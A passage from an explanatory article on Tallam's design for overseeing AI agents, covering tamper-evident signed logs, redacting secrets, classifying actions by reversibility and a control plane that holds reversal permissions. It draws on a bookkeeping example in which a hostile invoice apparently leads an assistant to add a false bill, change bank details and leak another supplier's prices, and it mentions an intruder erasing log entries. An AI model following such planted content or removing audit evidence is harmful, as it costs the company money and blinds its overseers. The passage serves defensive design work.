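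An intruder who controls the log could try to remove the evidence. Tallam has the platform sign each entry and link it to the others, so that changed or missing entries can be detected. An investigator with only some of the entries should still be able to set limits on what the agents may have done, if the log distinguishes a missing entry from a period when nothing happened. In Tallam's test on 1,000 artificial workflows, these limits always included everything the agents had done.

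A log can become a security risk because it may contain passwords or customers' details that passed through the agent. In Tallam's design, the platform can remove this information before it signs an entry. After signing, any correction goes into a new entry and the original is left unchanged.

### Which actions can a platform undo?

Tallam classifies actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. For the bookkeeper's company, the differences might look like this:

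| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a false bill | Void it | A payment, if Friday's run came first |
| Changing a supplier's bank account | Restore the old details | Payments already sent to the new account |
| Paying a bill | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money | The full loss, if neither does |
| Sending another supplier's prices | None | Northgate knows the prices |

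A platform can use this classification before the agent acts. Under Tallam's design, an irreversible action needs explicit permission in the company's policy. The company might let the assistant add bills freely but hold every reply with an attachment until the bookkeeper has looked at it. Timing also affects an action's class. The false bill is easy to void on Thursday, so reviewing new bills daily would be more useful than reviewing them after the payments have gone out.

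Rolling back a whole run is harder than voiding one bill. The platform needs a record of the state before each change and a way to reverse it, which many services don't offer. Other people and agents may also have acted in the meantime. If a colleague has corrected a supplier's address since the assistant changed the bank account, restoring the old record would erase the correction.

Reversing an action requires separate permission. The assistant isn't allowed to delete bills, so it can't remove the one it added by mistake. Under Tallam's design, a policy that permits an action also permits its reversal if the conditions for the action no longer hold. The control plane can hold that permission instead of the assistant and use it only on the mistakenly added bill, so a hostile invoice can't make the assistant delete other bills.
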